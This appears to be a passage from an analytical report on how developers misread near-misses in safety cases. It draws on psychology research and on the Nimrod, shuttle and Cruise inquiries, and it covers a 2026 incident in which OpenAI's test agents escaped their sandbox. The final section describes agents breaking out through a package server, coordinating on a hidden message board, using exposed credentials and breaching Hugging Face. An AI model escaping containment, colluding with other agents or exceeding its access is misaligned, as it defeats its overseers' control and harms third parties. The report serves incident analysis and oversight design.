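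Under Bayes' rule, this near-miss should count against the design as much as a failure would. Suppose the flaw causes a problem on 5 per cent of launches if the design is adequate and on 50 per cent if it isn't, and that the position of the sun prevents the loss of the craft half the time in either case. The probability of a near-miss is then 2.5 per cent if the design is adequate and 25 per cent if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The ratio for losing the craft is also 0.1, because the position of the sun doesn't depend on the design. Either event should therefore lower an observer's confidence in the design as much as the incident in the earlier worked example, while a launch without trouble should raise it a little.

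In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of a near-miss chose a riskier option. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that near-misses change how dangerous the consequences seem, but not how likely people think failure is. If so, the risk estimate in a safety case could stay the same while the people relying on it took bigger risks.

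The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, published two hurricane experiments in 2011. In the first, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 business students and people with an interest in risk decided whether to insure a new house against floods. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near-miss the year before, and a third heard of near-misses in each of the past three seasons. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people who knew of a near-miss chose less insurance, and that this was true of experts in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as members of the public. In the second experiment, people with a near-miss in their past were less willing to evacuate. Three dry years can be real evidence that a house is well placed, so choosing less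 insurance is a mistake only if chance alone kept the water out.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near-miss depends on how they interpret it. They studied household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, with participants of varying expertise. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and led to more precautions. Dillon calls the first kind resilient and the second vulnerable. The invented company could truthfully write either that its agent took nothing from the stranger's server or that the agent was one correct password away from the stranger's files. On this evidence, readers of the first version would be more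 relaxed about the next test.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) reports a later experiment designed to find the reason. People who heard about a harmless near-miss took fewer protective measures against a hurricane than people who heard about a near-miss with obvious bad consequences or heard nothing. Their risk tolerance was no different, but they had become more optimistic in general.

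The evidence on near-misses is weaker than the evidence on outcome bias. Most of these experiments come from one small group of researchers and mainly used hypothetical choices. Dillon also describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of real evacuations. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after some residents had evacuated, and the study found that this played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. More generally, a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues found that only about half of statistically significant results replicated, according to Replication Index, a blog about research credibility.

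### Good news and bad news

Research on belief updating tests more directly whether people weigh good and bad news alike, because it compares how much they revise their beliefs after each. In an experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao (2011), people estimated how they ranked in a group of ten for intelligence or looks. They then learned three times whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of the group, and revised their estimate each time. Eil and Rao knew the odds behind each comparison, so they could calculate the correct revision. Participants stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but gave bad news too little weight and responded to it erratically. The asymmetry did not appear when the rank was an arbitrary number unrelated to any personal quality.

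Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chances of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average risk for people like them, and later estimated their own risk again. Their estimates changed more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher.

Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic. Suppose a man thinks the average risk of an illness is 40 per cent and puts his own at 20 per cent because he is fit. He then learns that the average is 30 per cent. He should lower his estimate, since the illness is rarer than he thought. But the method classes the news as bad because 30 is more than 20, so it would record him as ignoring bad news. Shah and colleagues showed that simulated people who followed Bayes' rule exactly could produce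 the optimistic pattern. They also found that participants looked pessimistic about pleasant events, a reversal one would expect from a statistical artefact.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that these analyses were flawed. They reported the bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events, and found that people's revisions were closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compares 27 people's revisions with those Bayes' rule would have given. The participants revised their beliefs less after bad news than after good (d = 0.48), whereas the simulated Bayesian revisions were larger after bad news. The kind of artefact Shah and colleagues described would not explain that result.

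Later studies have not settled the dispute. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including Shah, ran three pre-registered experiments with 300 people in total. Participants seemed to update optimistically even about neutral events, where neither direction was good news, and wishful thinking does not easily explain that. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports a very small optimistic bias (d = 0.16) in a study of 604 people. About 47 per cent gave more weight to good news, 33 per cent gave more to bad news, and the rest treated them equally. Kai Barron (2021) tested beliefs about purely financial prospects and found no asymmetry. On average, participants revised their beliefs by close to the amount Bayes' rule prescribes.

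The evidence that people discount bad news in general is therefore weak. It is stronger for beliefs about one's own abilities, though those findings also vary between experiments. An engineer's belief about a system they built is partly a belief about their own competence, so Eil and Rao's experiment may be a better guide to it than Barron's.

### Biased assimilation

People may also dismiss unwelcome evidence as poor before it can lead to a revision. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither side had the better method overall. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted,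 a tendency called biased assimilation. They also said the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

The finding that views become more extreme has held up less well. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and found that people on both sides generally moved their views towards the evidence they saw. There is more evidence that people's views bias how they judge the quality of research. Jonathan Koehler (1993) found that practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with them.

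It can be reasonable to doubt an unexpected result. If a trusted thermometer and a new one disagree, the new one is more likely to be faulty, and a developer with strong evidence of safety similarly has grounds to doubt an unexpected failed test. But checking only the failures makes the measured failure rate too low. Suppose a system would fail 10 per cent of sound tests. A developer runs 1,000 tests, of which 200 are faulty and pass or fail at random, and records 180 failures. It checks the failures and discards the 100 that came from faulty tests. That leaves 80 failures in 900 tests, or 8.9 per cent, because the count still includes 100 passes from faulty tests. Checking every test would give the correct figure of 80 in 800, or 10 per cent.

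In this example, the one-sided check is still better than no check, which would have given 18 per cent. But it does not help with tests that can only pass, such as the invented company's gateway logs, because a developer that investigates only failures never examines them.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. Participants read scenarios and gave probabilities for different outcomes. Some learned the outcome first and had to give the probabilities that someone who didn't know it would have given. They gave that outcome a higher probability than participants who hadn't been told it. A meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found an average effect of d = 0.39.

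This bias works against a developer after an incident. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those judging beforehand, 24 per cent thought it should, but 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city was at fault for not doing so. Similarly, an investigator who knows that the agent escaped through a relay will easily spot the one line about the relay in a long configuration file, but the engineer who approved the file had no reason to single it out. A developer may well be right to say that critics are exaggerating how foreseeable an incident was.

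That is a defence against blame, but the safety claim still has to change. An incident nobody could have foreseen may even damage a safety case more than a foreseeable one, because it suggests that the developer's method of finding hazards misses some. Hindsight bias can also help a developer. After a year without incidents, safety may look inevitable and a risky release may look cautious. A dated record of what people expected beforehand would guard against both mistakes.

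### Safety engineers and other professionals

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who write or review safety cases treat good and bad evidence alike. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case, then show one group favourable test results and the other unfavourable results of equal strength. They would then compare the change in each group's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

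Studies of neighbouring professions give some indication. Dillon and Tinsley's spacecraft experiment included NASA staff. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases of patient injury, in versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Expert reviewers evidently show outcome bias too, but here it made them harsher.

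Safety specialists may recognise near-misses better than most people do. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an opinion article for workplace safety professionals, contends that they are almost the only people who routinely treat near-misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. That is a practitioner's impression, and the risk experts in the hurricane experiments did no better than the public. Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about confirmation bias in assurance work is plausible given what is known about psychology in general, but few studies have tested it on assurance practitioners.

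### Companies with money at stake

Companies don't necessarily share their staff's biases. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examines a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. Staff reported more near-misses when the organisation emphasised safety more and when a project had higher stakes. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both conditions also made people more likely to distinguish a near-miss from a success. An AI company might therefore handle near-misses better than the student experiments suggest.

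Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied near-misses at airlines. According to Georgetown University's account of their paper, success makes organisations complacent because managers settle into routines and look less hard for improvements. Newswise reports that the researchers warned that airlines might be overlooking near-misses they consider benign. Madsen recommended paying attention to events that the industry once thought unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often. The evidence comes from real companies, but it is observational, so it is harder to separate the effect of near-misses from other differences between airlines.

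The laboratory experiments show that people can misjudge outcomes even when they have no financial motive and are trying to be fair. A developer's good faith therefore doesn't prove that it has weighed an incident correctly. But the experiments can't show how often companies make these mistakes, or how large the mistakes are after several people have reviewed a document, because participants judged alone and usually had little or nothing to lose. At a company, a colleague may catch an error, or everybody may share it because they all want the same product released.

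The experiments also cannot show why a particular company excused an incident. Its staff may have sincerely believed that the incident was bad luck, or they may have understood the evidence and published a more favourable account because a delay would be expensive. If the belief was sincere, describing near-misses as disasters that almost happened might correct it, but this would do little about a commercial motive. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence could help in either case.

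## What happened to safety arguments after accidents in other industries

Accidents led to most of the safety-case regimes that AI companies now borrow from. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces Britain's nuclear regime to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and its offshore regime to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. A regime for high-rise housing followed the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. Official inquiries into later accidents have reconstructed what engineers and managers knew beforehand and what they concluded from it under financial and time pressure. Because inquiries examine only systems that failed, they can show how organisations misread warnings but not how often this happens.

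### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire-suppression system and that the crew could not get to. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case 18 months before the accident. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

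Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The people compiling the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. They collected old design documents showing that the aircraft was safe and did little to look for ways it might not be.

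Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but it was weaker than it looked. Engineers had modified the aircraft, including for air-to-air refuelling, and the RAF had flown it much harder since the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from when the aircraft was younger and used differently. The record also included safety problems. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. In November 2004, four months before the manufacturer finished the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Ministry of Defence treated such incidents as one-offs and did not consider what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

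This is a fairly pure example of asymmetric handling. Safe flights were added to a running total, while each leak or rupture was treated separately, so no pattern was recognised. Haddon-Cave found that 40 per cent of the risks listed in the safety case, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated. Officials accepted the case during a slide presentation. The aircraft could not have passed under a rule that treats a claim as unsupported while a doubt remains open.

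### O-rings and foam

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, with seven astronauts on each. Both times engineers had known about the fault for years.

Challenger's fault was in its booster rockets, whose joints relied on pairs of rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but on some flights the gas eroded them. The manufacturer, Thiokol, calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* recounts that NASA approved further flights based on that small margin. In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found erosion of 0.171 inches. The calculation had assumed that the first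 ring would seal, but on this flight it never did, and the gas also eroded the backup ring.

Safety claims are rarely refuted so clearly, and NASA's procedures did register the refutation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to hold until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. The constraint threatened his own schedule, and he had the authority to waive it. He did so for every later flight, including Challenger's last. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the new data at the next flight review and checking that they fell within existing experience.

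In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized another argument from the same reviews. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In experiments, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Although the bridge still stands, it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. In terms of likelihood ratios, partial erosion was much more probable if the joint was defective than if it worked as designed, so it should have lowered confidence in the joint. Officials instead compared it with total failure, which made it look like good news.

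The January 1985 flight also shows that people can excuse a failure with a true explanation without acting on what it predicts. The O-rings had been at 53°F, the coldest of any launch to that date, and Thiokol told NASA that low temperature had made the leak more likely. Bench tests that spring supported this. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. The engineers could therefore explain how cold had contributed to the leak and predict a higher risk at the next cold launch. But they thought such weather was unlikely to return to Florida, and NASA had set no temperature limit based on the prediction when it launched Challenger on another cold morning a year later.

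Before each flight, technicians forced air through the joints to check for leaks. Passing this test was meant to show that a joint was sound, but the test was probably helping to damage the joints. The commission found that air at higher pressure blew more holes in the putty protecting the rings. As NASA raised the pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent.

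Feynman also noticed a double standard in how NASA officials used flight history. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. The officials objected that those rockets were unmanned and that crewed flight called for engineering judgement, but they then cited the high success rate of past crewed missions. Management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

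Columbia's fault was in the foam insulation on the external fuel tank. The original specification required that the tank shed no debris, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were too fragile to withstand much impact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographs of foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Some of the largest pieces came from a ramp at the front of the tank, where a strut joined it to the orbiter, and the first known loss there was in 1983. NASA closed the matter before the next flight because technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork contained no reference to correcting the cause.

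In October 2002 another piece broke off the ramp and tore the insulation on one of the boosters. The argument on a slide headed "Rationale for Flight" was that foam had not seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, three of them with known losses from this ramp. By the rule of three, 112 flights without serious damage support a claim that such damage would occur on no more than about one flight in 37. Only the three flights with known losses are evidence of how dangerous the large pieces were. If each loss had an even chance of causing serious damage, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did.

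NASA's headquarters safety office added an estimate that the ramp had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its foam on the next flight. The board called this sleight of hand. The calculation left out three earlier losses, pooled the ramp with a neighbouring one that had never shed foam, and in effect counted flights without photographs as flights without losses. Only 72 missions had photographs good enough to show the ramp. It had lost foam on seven of them (about 10 per cent), including Columbia's last. Nobody had noticed two of the seven losses until the board asked NASA to look through its old film.

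A much closer call came in 1988, when debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate covering an antenna. The mission's commander told the board that the heat might have burned through without the plate. Mission control had asked the Atlantis crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. When foam hit Columbia 14 years later, managers declined to have the crew inspect the orbiter or to request images of it in orbit.

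### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident and later joined the Columbia board's staff, calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance. It begins when engineers analyse an anomaly and conclude that the system can tolerate it, which sets a precedent. The next similar anomaly then seems to prove that the system is behaving as expected, and accepting a somewhat worse one extends the precedent only slightly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's record of tolerated damage to an elastic waistband, which stretches to fit more.

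Vaughan's *System Effects* describes engineers and managers who all knew about the problem and believed they had followed the rules, so its explanation does not depend on anyone hiding bad news. The order in which the evidence arrived also made it hard to interpret. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The most alarming events happened in unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, and the most common events had become routine.

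NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts, because everybody could see how these might destroy a shuttle. But managers discounted evidence when a fault was ambiguous and shuttles kept surviving it. This pattern is more specific than a general bias towards good news, and probably harder for people inside NASA to notice.

The board also found that NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when engineers changed a design or replaced a part, but not when something went wrong. NASA therefore did not revise its hazard report on foam after the October 2002 loss. Managers had recorded that loss as an "action" for the tank project, although they had treated earlier known losses from the ramp as formal anomalies. The programme's rules did not require an action to be raised at the next flight review. The deadline for explaining the loss slipped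 until after Columbia's launch.

### The Cruise collision

Driverless cars are more like frontier AI, since their behaviour comes largely from machine learning and their makers update the software often. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In April 2023 it reported that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable setting.

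On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review Cruise's response to the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to review the crash itself. Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 that Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. A human driver had caused that impact, but not the dragging that followed. More than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's vehicle regulator the day after the crash, but Cruise's representatives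 did not bring it up. They had planned to let a video show it, and a poor internet connection interfered with some of the showings. Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure to bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and accepted a $500,000 fine.

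The dragging counted against any claim that the software would respond safely after a collision. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and fixed it. In the recall notice, Cruise estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower rate. The higher rate therefore fits Cruise's experience much better, unless the company had other evidence for the lower one.

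### Duties to look again

After Piper Alpha, regulations of 1992 required British offshore operators to resubmit each safety case every three years. Since 2005, they have instead had to review each case thoroughly at least every five years, revise it in between where appropriate, and get the regulator's acceptance before making a material change. Nuclear site licences require operators to reassess their safety cases periodically and systematically, in practice about every ten years. A separate licence condition requires them to record, investigate and report incidents.

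A duty to review a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone reconsiders it. Thomas, in an article on the website of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, reports a nuclear regulator's test of whether a safety case is fit for purpose. Part of the test is whether staff can use the case day to day, since many cases "once produced and approved, are rarely looked at again". Haddon-Cave cites similar testimony from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

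Aviation relies more on separating the people who investigate from the people who might be at fault. Under international rules, an accident investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the aviation regulator, which lets it criticise the regulator. It can only recommend changes, although by its own count recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. Britain's armed forces moved towards a similar separation after the Nimrod inquiry. The Military Aviation Authority has regulated defence flying since 2010, and NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), a Ministry of Defence statement on the twentieth anniversary of the crash, lists the authority among the inquiry's most significant results.

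Confidential reporting is meant to reveal hazards before they cause a crash. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to share such warnings across airlines. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports.

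Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from these reports. The reports are also a poor basis for estimating how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to send them. A rise in reports may mean that more is going wrong or that people are more willing to report it. The reports are valuable because they reveal kinds of failure that nobody had considered, which a safety case needs at least as much as a failure rate.

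### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, published the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to put their effort into finding ways the system could become dangerous instead. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to improve it. It gives the Nimrod as its example.

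Defenders of safety cases accept most of the criticism. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed the standard notation for drawing them, warned in 2008 of the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why that is acceptable. He also thought that organisations too often had people who could write a safety case but nobody who could challenge one. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid wanted the top claim to be that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave would have kept the method, which he called invaluable when people use it properly, but he wanted to go further and rename the documents "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed that idea and rejected it.

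Other replies include objections in the argument itself. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows only as engineers list reasons for doubt and eliminate them. Kelly's notation has had symbols for challenges since 2021, so readers can see an objection beside the claim it disputes.

Psychology offers some support for this. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment on capital punishment in which people rated research more highly when it agreed with their views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite greatly reduced the bias. A reviewer could ask the same question about every excuse in an incident report. But this was a laboratory task with students, and no published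 trial seems to have compared safety cases written with and without explicit counter-arguments to see which missed fewer hazards.

The record of independent challenge in the NASA and Nimrod cases is discouraging. NASA's four levels of flight review were formal, adversarial and open to all, yet they approved the O-rings and the foam every time. Vaughan argues that this happened because the reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so each level inherited the analysis of the one below. An outside safety panel was independent but visited too seldom. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to ask intelligent questions.

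However, these challengers lacked the means to challenge. The Rogers Commission, in its chapter *The Silent Safety Program*, reported that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before Challenger's launch. It recommended an independent safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and local safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Columbia is therefore evidence against nominal independence, but it is little evidence about what a reviewer with separate funding, raw data and the power to run tests could have achieved.

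### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI company shares the conditions that led to failure in these cases. The people who want to release the system also collect most of the evidence about it, and they work to a schedule. They treat an experimental system as an established product, as successive inquiries said NASA did with the shuttle. When a model behaves oddly month after month without causing an accident, its developer gets the same mixture of warnings and reassurance that NASA had.

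AI models change much faster than aircraft or oil platforms. The Nimrod entered service in 1969, and the shuttle flew 113 missions in 22 years. A review every five or ten years suits an oil platform, but an AI company may replace its best model several times in one year. By the time investigators understand an incident, the model involved may be out of use, and the developer can say that its successor does not have the fault. That may be true, but then the developer also can't cite the old model's months without incident as evidence that the new one is safe.

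The design of an AI system changes too often for a safety record to build up. NASA wrongly stated on its foam slide that the ramp's design had not changed, so some of the flights it cited were evidence about a different part. AI developers change the model, its instructions, its tools and its filters, often separately. Airlines can count accidents per flight hour because one hour in the air is much like another, but AI has no such unit. A developer may log millions of conversations in a day, but they would provide very little evidence about the safety of an agent with access to a company's servers.

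Engineers also understood rubber and foam far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Feynman complained that NASA relied on past luck without knowing why O-ring erosion varied, and in AI that lack of understanding is normal. Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

A developer that has kept the model and its logs can rerun an AI incident hundreds of times, changing one circumstance at a time. NASA could not refly Columbia's last mission with the foam intact, so in this respect AI investigators are better placed and have less reason than NASA had to leave "unusual circumstances" untested.

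## Early warnings and near-misses inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and went looking for the answers. As at NASA, some staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August reconstructs those signs in enough detail to compare what people knew at each date with what they did about it.

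### The weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. For many tasks it blocked internet access but let agents fetch software from an internal package server, which could go online for limited purposes. This setup was safe only if agents couldn't get online through the server, agents on separate tasks couldn't work together, and staff would notice if either happened.

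Agents first wrote a file of their own to the server on 20 April. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the server and failed, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone noticed. This near-miss slightly strengthened a control argument and weakened a trustworthiness argument.

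On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and over time the notes became a message board. Agents could use it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Again, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing at the time. The notes cast doubt on the assumption that separate runs were independent, because if agents share what they learn, they can all use a way out that one of them finds.

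By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the server, partly with information from the board. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed. This is the earliest warning that OpenAI says its staff saw. It was a rebutting defeater, since it directly contradicted the claim that these agents had no internet access. OpenAI has not said how the team classified the discovery or whom it told.

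On 26 May, agents in unrelated research, which had controlled internet access, found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and used them to create files on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion. But more than six weeks before the intrusion, it gave reason to doubt that agents who got online would leave other people's accounts alone.

On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but the activity may have looked normal for a hacking test. Agents taking such a test would be expected to scan, so the scan alone was weak evidence of a problem. Their use of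 the server to reach other parts of the network was much stronger evidence, because the hacking was supposed to stay inside the sandbox. Agents had also gained administrator-level control of the server the day before, and they kept it for another week.

Late on 4 July, the server failed under the volume of agent activity. Responders investigated an alert the next day and this time discovered the administrator-level access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

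As security work, the response was quick and fairly thorough, but responders treated the event as a fault in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. A team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Rebuilding the server also wiped the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, describes this as a side effect.

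The restart depended on the explanation that the flaw in the server was the whole problem. Staff could have tested this, because if it was true, agents on the repaired server should have stayed inside. Three attempts to get out on 6 July failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The agents that built it ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the first route to the internet existed. The model may have learned the behaviour during that training, and repairing the server would not have removed it.

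The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to check whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. The alert came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, but following it up led OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. The lack of an alert in the twelve days since the restart had been very weak evidence that the repair had worked.

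### Where the warnings went

Better monitoring would have helped, but OpenAI also did not act on detections it already had. People had found the message board two weeks before the agents breached Hugging Face, and others had seen it more than a month before that. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the comparison is generous to OpenAI, because it had also used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

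Part of the trouble was that no single team was responsible for handling the behaviour. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A security team that finds an intruder on a server asks how the intruder got in and how to keep it out, and the responders answered those questions on 5 July. Somebody also needed to ask why agents on unrelated tasks were cooperating, and whether a model that had learned to cooperate would still do so on a repaired server. Those questions belong to alignment research, the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend.

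OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much this mattered. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should have", which is a clearer admission. The summary also lists weak escalation as a contributor to the incident. The next section covers OpenAI's wider explanation of the causes and the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

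OpenAI has since changed its rules. It is listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and specifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to the principle in Barrett and colleagues' method that an unresolved doubt counts against the developer.

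The new rule still depends on a person or monitor classing the alert as severe, and an alert about scanning during a hacking test might not qualify. The list of escalation triggers therefore matters more than the time limit. OpenAI was still developing the list when it published the report.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

At OpenAI in 2026, the warnings apparently did not reach the right people. A year earlier, the people making the decision had received a warning but gave it too little weight.

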